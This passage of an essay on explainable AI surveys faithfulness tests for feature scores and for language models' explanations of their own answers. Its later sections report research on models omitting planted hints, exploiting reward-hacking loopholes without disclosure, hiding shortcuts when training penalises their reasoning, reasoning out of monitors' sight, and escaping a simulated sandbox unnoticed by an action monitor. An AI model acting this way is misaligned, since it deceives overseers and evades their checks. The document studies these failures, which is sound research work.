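Another criticism is that explanations can protect secrecy, the kind of opacity that XAI does not address. A company that gives every customer a clear reason can claim to be open while keeping its model and data secret. Counterfactual explanations suit this purpose because, as Pamuk notes, their recipients do not need access to the model or data, so arguments for trade secrecy count in their favour. Wachter and colleagues advertised this advantage in their paper's title with the phrase "without Opening the Black Box".

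Zednik defends this arrangement by arguing that an applicant's personal data belongs to the applicant, but the structures and processes that handle it belong to the company. That seems reasonable for the applicant with the outdated file, who can correct the record without seeing any code. Publishing the model would probably not have helped them find the error.

If the bank says that debt was decisive, the applicant has to trust the bank, because only someone who can run the model can check the claim. The bank might also have several true explanations and choose the least embarrassing one, such as citing debt when the model also relied on postcode.

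Individual explanations reveal a little about a secret model. If all 1,024 possible applicants in the ten-feature example compared their decisions, together they would know the whole model. Real applicants rarely know one another, and real models have far too many possible inputs to be reconstructed this way, but a consumer group that collected enough explanations might notice a pattern the lender had not mentioned.

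Burrell's remedy for secrecy, confidential inspection by a trusted auditor, would address the problem more directly. The auditor could rerun the applicant's case with the debt corrected, check that the decision changes, and then test whether changing the postcode also changes it. The applicant would still get only a one-sentence explanation, but someone outside the bank would have checked whether it was true and what it left out.

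## Tests of whether feature scores match the model

Feature scores are harder to check than counterfactual explanations. Anyone with the model can recompute a SHAP score from its formula, but that only confirms the arithmetic. To test whether the scores identify the features the model relies on, we would need a list of those features. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we had such a list, we would not need the scores.

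Researchers have therefore designed indirect tests that don't rely on people's opinions of an explanation. Most use image classifiers, where each pixel is a feature and the scores form a heat map over the picture.

### Randomising the model's weights

Replacing a neural network's weights with random numbers destroys what it has learned, so a faithful explanation of its output should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new heat map with the original. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise arbitrary answers, and compared its heat maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

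The plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, passed both tests. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers, also passed both. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They still outlined the bird in the photograph, much as an edge detector would, which is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

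Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by its difference from the blank. The multiplication makes the image itself show up in the map, so the bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized. The signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, lost all relation to those in the original map almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

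Passing this test proves little, because even a method that ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order would pass. Its ranking would change with the weights, just as a correct one would. Failing is more informative, although a method that fails may still reveal something about the network's architecture. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and finds that the heat maps change substantially.

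### Deleting the highest-ranked features

If a ranking is right, removing the top features should affect the output more than removing others. For the refused loan, LIME and SHAP both rank income above debt. The ranking passes this test because replacing the income changes the score more than replacing the debt. With images, researchers blank out the top-ranked pixels in stages and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. An *insertion* test starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first.

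Removing pixels to test feature scores can mislead because the model was not trained on photographs with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues took a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the photographs with a uniform colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was evidently still there, and much of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the altered photographs being unlike its training data.

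ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests a ranking of pixels by deleting the top-ranked ones from every training and test image, training a network from scratch on what remains, and measuring its accuracy. If the ranking is good, this should lower accuracy more than deleting random pixels does. On three large image collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random deletion and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, was no improvement. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which measures how much the values vary across the copies, did far better.

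In one test, the gradient's maps depended on the network's weights, but in another they were no better than chance at finding the pixels that a new network would need.

The test also has a weakness, because it measures the accuracy of the new network, while the scores describe the original one. Suppose a lender's data contains both annual salary and monthly pay, and its model uses only annual salary. Scores that give all the credit to annual salary are correct, but deleting it and retraining would hardly reduce accuracy, because the new model could use monthly pay. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and delete different fractions of the features to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures which features matter to a model's accuracy, not to a particular prediction, which is what a loan applicant wants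 explained.

#### Flaws in the deletion tests

Later work gives defenders of feature scores good reason to question these results. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR's results depend heavily on the shape of the deleted area. They erased half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, without using the model to choose which pixels to erase, and then retrained it. Accuracy was 71% when the erased pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle.

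Song and colleagues then smoothed existing heat maps with two standard filters. They proved that smoothing cannot add information about the model, yet one filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other in 74. A revised version of the test had the same bias. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two highest-scoring methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels. Those two methods may therefore have scored well partly because of the shape of their maps.

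Deletion without retraining has a different problem, which is the choice of what to put in place of a deleted pixel. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even with a model that is only a weighted sum. To see why, take the model

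output = 2A + 5B

for a case where A is 10 and B is 1. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 20, and setting B to zero lowers it by 5, so the test favours methods that rank A first. Adding 1 to either feature as "noise" changes the output by 2 for A and by 5 for B, so now the test favours methods that rank B first. Both rankings are true of the model, since A contributes more to this output and B has the larger weight.

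Picard and colleagues found that none of the standard replacements they tried both removed the information from an image and kept it realistic. Insertion tests ranked the methods more consistently, but most of their score came from steps where the images were highly unrealistic. The researchers propose designing a separate replacement for each model, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

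Deletion tests on tabular data can also create unrealistic inputs. For example, changing a 60-year-old applicant's age to 25 but leaving 35 years of employment in the file describes a person who could not exist. If the model's output then changes oddly, the cause may be the impossible input rather than the feature scores. Deletion tests therefore provide only weak evidence for or against a scoring method.

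The tests remain in common use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) rates methods by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and tries two kinds of replacement because the choice is likely to affect the results. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises the further objection that neither score constrains the calculation inside the network. A map can score well because the network reaches the right output from the altered images through an unusual calculation.

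### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to build a model that is known in advance to rely on a particular feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes how to do this with X-rays. The researchers add a watermark that indicates the diagnosis. They also reassign some of the labels so that the medical signs become poor predictors, because otherwise a model could rely on those signs instead of the watermark. A model can then be highly accurate only by using the watermark, so a faithful method should give the watermark high scores.

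This design comes closest to providing known correct answers, but a planted watermark may be much easier to find than whatever a real model relies on. *AttributionLab* (2023), which makes everything in the test synthetic, acknowledges that its settings may appear primitive next to real data. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but passing doesn't show that it would detect a model's reliance on, for example, a subtle combination of income and debt.

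*Feature salience* (2026) varies how informative the planted feature is. The researchers used 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the mark helped to tell them apart. In another, half of each group had it, so it didn't help. In the third, the watermark appeared only in the test pictures. The study concludes that the explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is.

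This is a problem for developers who use heat maps to check whether a model relies on irrelevant clues, as LIME did with the word "Posting" in the religious and atheist posts. A bright patch over a watermark might not mean that the model learned to use it as a clue to the animal in the picture. The scores can still be faithful to the model, because a watermark that reveals nothing about the animal can affect the output, for instance if the network uses it to correct for the pixels underneath. The high score would then correctly reflect the watermark's effect on the output, but wrongly suggest that the watermark and the animal are related in the data.

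Researchers have begun to test language models with planted causes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP scores for the internal features that sparse autoencoders find. With ordinary text, a poor result could mean that SHAP failed or that the test was too insensitive to detect success. The researchers therefore delete the one word that makes a sentence positive or negative, or add an emotional clause to a neutral sentence. They first check that the model's output moves in the expected direction, then test whether SHAP finds the internal features that changed and whether its scores match the effect of switching those features off.

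### Comparing methods on the same case

Running several methods on one prediction and checking whether they agree takes much less work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen two explanations differ on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a particular loan.

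Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. Some of their results use *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Data | Methods | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Words in news articles | Most pairs of methods | Under 10% of the top 11 words in the same position |
| Regions of photographs | LIME and SHAP | 95% of top regions shared, 85% in the same position |
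| Pixels of photographs | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |
| Defendants' records | 10 of 15 pairs of methods | Negative rank correlation for some defendants |

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the weighted sum above, the gradient ranks B first because B has the larger weight, while a method that multiplies weight by value ranks A first. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to such differences and argue that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense. According to *GRANITE* (2026), dependence between features alone can cause disagreement, even in a model without interactions.

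Agreement between methods does not prove that their scores match the model either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning, but notes that methods can all agree and still be wrong. For the refused loan, LIME and SHAP agree that income mattered most, but both understate how much a reference income would have helped.

#### What practitioners did about conflicts

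In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. When participants thought the two explanations conflicted and one came from SHAP, they chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the model.

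Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five described no way of deciding, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The group is too small to give precise percentages, but its members knew the methods, and most had no principled way to choose between them.

#### Newer results on unstable scores

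Even a single method can give different scores for the same case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME and the usual sampling version of SHAP rely on random samples, so rerunning them on the same input changes the scores. The researchers also replaced exact ages with age bands. This reversed the model's prediction in at most 5.8% of cases, but it materially changed the SHAP scores in a large majority. The change in the score for age exceeded random variation in all six planned conditions for SHAP, but in only two for LIME. That doesn't necessarily make LIME more dependable, since greater random variation would also hide a change.

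Feature scores also vary with the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the two models' three most important features differed in at least one place, and in 8% they had none in common. Even if each list is faithful to its own model, the reasons given to a loan applicant could depend on which of several suitable models the lender chose.

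*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every feature in order. For example, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on salary, and the next a model that relies mainly on monthly pay. A ranking must then either change between the two models or be wrong about one of them, unless it declares the two features tied.

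### What SHAP scores cannot reveal about a change

Applicants often want to know whether changing a feature would help them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably answer this better than random guessing.

The theorems cover every method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline group. Second, if the model adds a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. LIME does not generally have the first property, so the theorems do not apply to it.

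Suppose a lender's model scores people only on income. One applicant scores 20, and the average score among the lender's customers is 50, so income's SHAP score must be −30. In one possible model, the applicant's score rises as soon as their income does. In another, it first falls and rises only at much higher incomes. Both models can give this applicant 20 and produce an average of 50, so the applicant cannot tell from the −30 whether a small pay rise would help or hurt.

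Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible in general. One can keep a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and alter it elsewhere until the feature has any score one likes. Their main result concerns any rule for reading the scores:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of recognising a model in which raising the feature helps, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of recognising one in which it doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1. The same limit applies to rules for judging whether a nearby change in the feature has any effect.

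The proof assumes a flexible class of models, which includes most neural networks. It doesn't apply if we already know that the model is a weighted sum. Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no feature-score method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but this is a broader claim than the one Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

It is also a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tables of data and three image collections, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but there was no way to know beforehand when they would. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

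#### Running the model again

A simpler procedure works, which is to change the feature and run the model again. To find out whether a feature has any effect nearby, one can try n random values in that range. If the output cannot change too abruptly, an effect of a given size must show up for at least some share p of those values. The chance of detecting it is then at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, 22 runs give a 90% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change at once. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Checking one or two entries on a loan application would take far fewer, and a lender already has everything it needs to do this. Counterfactual explanations come from the same kind of rerun, so they can show the effect of a specific change, which a SHAP score can't.

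### A reader who cannot run the tests

A loan applicant cannot run any of these tests, because randomising weights requires access to the model, retraining also requires the data, and even the simplest deletion test requires permission to run the model. The data scientists in Krishna's study knew when two explanations conflicted, but an applicant normally receives only one and has no reason to suspect that another method, or another run of the same method, would have listed different features. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can manipulate such explanations to misrepresent the model.

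The lender would not help the applicant much by saying that its explanations had "passed a faithfulness test" without also saying which test it was and what passing it rules out. Sun (2026) argues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure is sufficient, and that faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader need separate evaluation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a set of scores, information that an auditor could use but few applicants could.

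Laypeople can trust feature scores only as much as they trust whoever checked them. The practical alternative is to ask a yes-or-no question whose answer someone else can check easily, such as "Would the bank have approved the loan if the debt had been £1,000 lower?" A regulator or ombudsman with access to the model could confirm the answer in one run. A lender could also let applicants change entries on an online form and see the new decision, although some applicants would use this to look for false entries that secure approval.

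## Tests of what language models say about their own answers

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary words, shorten the explanation on request and answer follow-up questions. Readers don't have to know what a baseline is or how to read a chart, so the first aim of XAI, making models understandable to the public, looks easy to meet. It is harder to judge whether these explanations meet the second aim, reducing the opacity of complex models, because there is usually nothing to check them against. When a language model turns SHAP scores into a paragraph, by contrast, someone can compare the paragraph with the scores.

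A language model can explain its answer before or after giving it. Reasoning written before the answer is called a *chain of thought*. Only this kind of explanation can influence the answer, because the model produces text piece by piece and each piece depends on everything before it. But a chain of thought leaves out the calculation that produces each word. Anthropic asks whether the steps its model Claude writes are the ones it actually took or sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

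### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues were able to put one explanation next to the calculation it was supposed to describe. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced the answer with an attribution graph, as they did for the capital of Texas. The graph showed two paths running in parallel:

- The approximate path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
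- The exact path used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph showed a different method. The researchers also traced the longer conversation that included this question and found the same two paths, so they were comparing the explanation with the calculation it was supposed to describe.

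They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people write about carrying, while its method of adding was whatever internal calculation got sums right. Nothing in training required the two to match. Most readers could follow the resulting explanation and would believe it, but it is not faithful to how the model adds.

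The last-digit step also affects answers to questions that don't look like sums. It was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the last digit of the year comes from adding 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced this step with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If a user asked the model where the year came from, its answer would probably not mention this addition.

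Some explanations do match how the model reached its answer. In another of their tests, the model read about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question never mentioned preeclampsia, but internal features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. The stated reason therefore did influence the answer, though other factors probably did too, since the model often seemed to apply several rules of thumb at once.

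Tracing a model's computation takes a specialist hours and fails for most prompts, so it can't show how often the model's explanations match that computation. To score thousands of explanations, researchers use tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Planting a hint

One approach plants a known cause, as the watermark tests did for images:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
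2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the explanations mention it, the model scores 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 25% and DeepSeek R1 scored 39% when Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Both models write a long chain of thought before answering, so they had room to mention the hint. The chains that left it out tended to be longer than those that included it.

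The same team also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole nearly every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

The two versions of the question differ only in the hint, so the hint is very likely what changed the answer. An explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out a decisive influence. But the score covers only influences that someone thought to plant, so it doesn't show how well the model explains its answers to questions without hints.

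Newer models also follow planted hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to count. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A high score on a hint test in 2026 might therefore mean that a model has become more likely to disclose a given hint, or only that the few hints it still follows are the kind it mentions.

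Researchers can also ask a model about something questionable it did by itself, without planting anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, questioned models that had tried to cheat on a task. Even the models that named what they had done often described it as allowed. AISI notes that they may have misunderstood the rules, in which case the description might have been accurate and the misunderstanding was the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called their behaviour acceptable on one occasion and unacceptable on another, so asking only once could easily give the wrong impression.

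### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In one of their tasks, a language model receives a description of a patient, classifies the patient as having heart disease or not, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives that answer and a description of a similar patient, and predicts the first model's answer for the similar patient. It then predicts again with the explanation included.

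The score compares the two rounds of guesses:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible increase in accuracy. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. A gain of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that it lowered accuracy.

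The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical, and the others cover employees likely to quit, people's incomes, responses to a bank's marketing, and dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The two cases in a pair differ in at most two features. In every dataset except the car dilemmas, both cases are real records, which avoids the impossible inputs that deletion tests can create. The researchers tested 18 models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3). Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors.

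Explanations helped the predictors for every model, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and correcting 11% to 36.5% of their wrong guesses. The result was similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. The models' inconsistent answers caused some of the remaining errors but were not the main cause. For one Gemma model, always guessing its most likely answer would have corrected 91% of the wrong guesses, while its explanations corrected 35%.

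#### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, even one unrelated to the model's calculation. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

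The difference is consistent enough to support their conclusion that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but it is small. The substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no information about the first model except its answer. The predictors apparently learned mostly how a capable language model would justify that answer, which is closer to a plausible account than to a report on one model's calculation.

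#### Explanations that misled every predictor

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Very small models had the highest rates, and the largest models were mostly at 6% to 8%.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, saying that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

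Misleading explanations of income predictions were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This wider pattern doesn't suggest that models are hiding a bias, although the example above does. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter to the task. The dilemmas still produced the lowest average gain of any dataset, 6%, compared with 42.8% for a diabetes dataset.

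### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model bases its decisions mainly on income and debt, and its explanations cite both. It also tends to refuse applications when a clerk has typed an irrelevant remark into the file, but its explanations never mention this. The model would score well on a prediction test that used ordinary files, because knowing about income and debt helps to predict most of its decisions. But it would score zero on a hint test that added the remark to files and checked whether the explanations mentioned it.

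The two results are compatible because the prediction test measures how useful explanations are on average, while the hint test looks for one particular omission in the cases where it matters. A good average does not help an applicant whose file contains the remark. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious, and that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport.

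An explanation can also pass the prediction test without describing how the model works. Someone who believed that Claude carries the one would predict its answers to simple sums perfectly, even if it used another method, as long as it adds correctly. The same problem arose with TREPAN's decision trees, which could agree with a network's outputs without describing how it reached them. Because a prediction test measures this kind of agreement, it provides good evidence about what a model will do but weaker evidence about why.

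Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. One chapter of Sun's thesis on language-model explanations is about how reliable the existing tests of chains of thought are.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training might make models' explanations readable and true when they aren't already. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school-level maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging solutions from a heavily trained model as from a less trained one.

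Their remedy pairs a strong model, the *prover*, which writes solutions, with a much weaker one, the *verifier*, which estimates whether each solution is correct. In some rounds the researchers reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in others for wrong solutions that fool it. They then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the process. Over time the verifier becomes harder to fool, so when the prover is rewarded for correct solutions, it has to write them so that a weak reader can see that each step is right.

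As training went on, people also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the researchers had trained it against a program rather than human readers. The prover's accuracy rose too, but less than it did with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". Meanwhile, people became worse at judging the solutions of the prover trained to deceive. Much the same training can therefore teach a model to make wrong solutions more convincing.

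The experiment is about checking a model's answers, not finding out how the model reached them. A reader can confirm that every line of a solution follows from the one before, even if the model calculated the answer in some other way. That may be enough for a maths problem, but it is less useful for a refused loan, where there is no correct answer to check and the applicant wants to know what the decision depended on.

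#### Recovering a formula from its description

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) used a similar arrangement to test faithfulness in *Evolving Explanations*. One language model described a known formula in words, and another reconstructed the formula from the description alone. A program then compared the two formulas on 200 sets of inputs. If they differed too much, the first model tried again in more detail. The five levels of detail ranged from a single sentence about the overall trend to a full term-by-term account.

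The reconstruction succeeded in 84% of 250 runs, usually at the second level, which requires only each term and the direction of its effect. The success rate was 100% for a formula that multiplied two quantities and 62% for a set of harder formulas. It was 90% for formulas that fitted their data badly, which is appropriate because a description can be faithful to a poor model.

This is a direct test of faithfulness, since the correct formula is available for comparison. But nobody has such a formula for a large language model, and the explainer here was describing another program rather than itself. The method may also favour descriptions that no layperson would want, because the second model can match the numbers only if the first includes them, and the easiest way to do that is to write out the formula. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave testing with human readers to future work.

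### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Its chain of thought often describes the shortcut before the model takes it. Penalising the model for describing the shortcut may not stop it from taking it, because the model can also avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

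In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google saw a model mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

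The first figure is misleading, as a rough calculation shows. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut. A developer who watched only the wording would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts, although it was taking more.

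The mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one small comparison.

Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by accident. According to a forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic did so in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and it was at least the second such accident. This alone doesn't show whether the training changed what the model writes. Reading more of the model's reasoning wouldn't show this either, because a model that had learned to leave things out would produce reasoning with no visible problems.

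The OpenAI experiment carried less of this risk because the helpful prover could not earn a reward for a wrong solution, however it was worded.

### Hard problems without written reasoning

These tests assume that the model writes down its reasoning. A model does not have to do so for problems it can solve internally, and recent models can do much more internally than earlier ones. Researchers measure this ability by not letting the model write out steps, then estimating how long a person would take to solve the problems it still gets right.

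For *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested models on 43 sets of tasks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of task that models could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, equivalent to two to four years of progress at the earlier rate. The same analysts had expected models to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

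AISI reached a similar result with maths problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Astra could solve problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI itself reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

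AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test shows what they can do, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they anticipated.

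Ordinary progress seems to make language models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text, which is what the first stage of training teaches, also reason better without written steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Later training can make models better at controlling the content of their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect this kind of monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

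Watching what a model does is only a partial substitute. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. When a monitor saw only the actions, the model escaped from the weakest simulated sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

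Such a model will still give a fluent explanation of an answer when asked. If it wrote no reasoning before answering, it composed that explanation afterwards, as in the example of carrying the one. Hint tests and prediction tests still work in this case, because they need only the model's answers and explanations. But they require putting many variations of the same question to the model, so someone with only one answer and one explanation cannot run them.

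## Experiments on what people understand from explanations

Only tests with people can show whether an explanation is understandable, and researchers rarely run them. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on XAI. They could confirm a test with people in only 128 of these papers (0.7%).

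The first search collected papers whose title or abstract mentioned XAI or a phrase such as "interpretable machine learning". The second kept only the 253 in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Three researchers scored each paper, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 109 of the remaining 237 included no test of their explanations on people.

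So nearly half of the papers whose abstracts seemed to describe a human evaluation didn't contain one. I trust this finding more than the 0.7%, because the second search was narrow and nobody read the 18,001 papers it excluded. The search left out "user study" and "participants", both common terms in such research. It would have missed *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), whose abstract mentions 3,800 participants, and *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), whose abstract mentions a user study with 96 people.

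Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure of 0.7% were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people. They also cite Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which involved users. So the true share is probably well above 0.7% but still a minority.

Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part. Others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. But laypeople do take part in this research. Of the 79 user evaluations that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, 33 involved general or non-expert users, 29 involved specialists such as radiologists, and 17 included both technical and non-technical people.

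### What the experiments measure

Researchers use "understanding" for several different outcomes:

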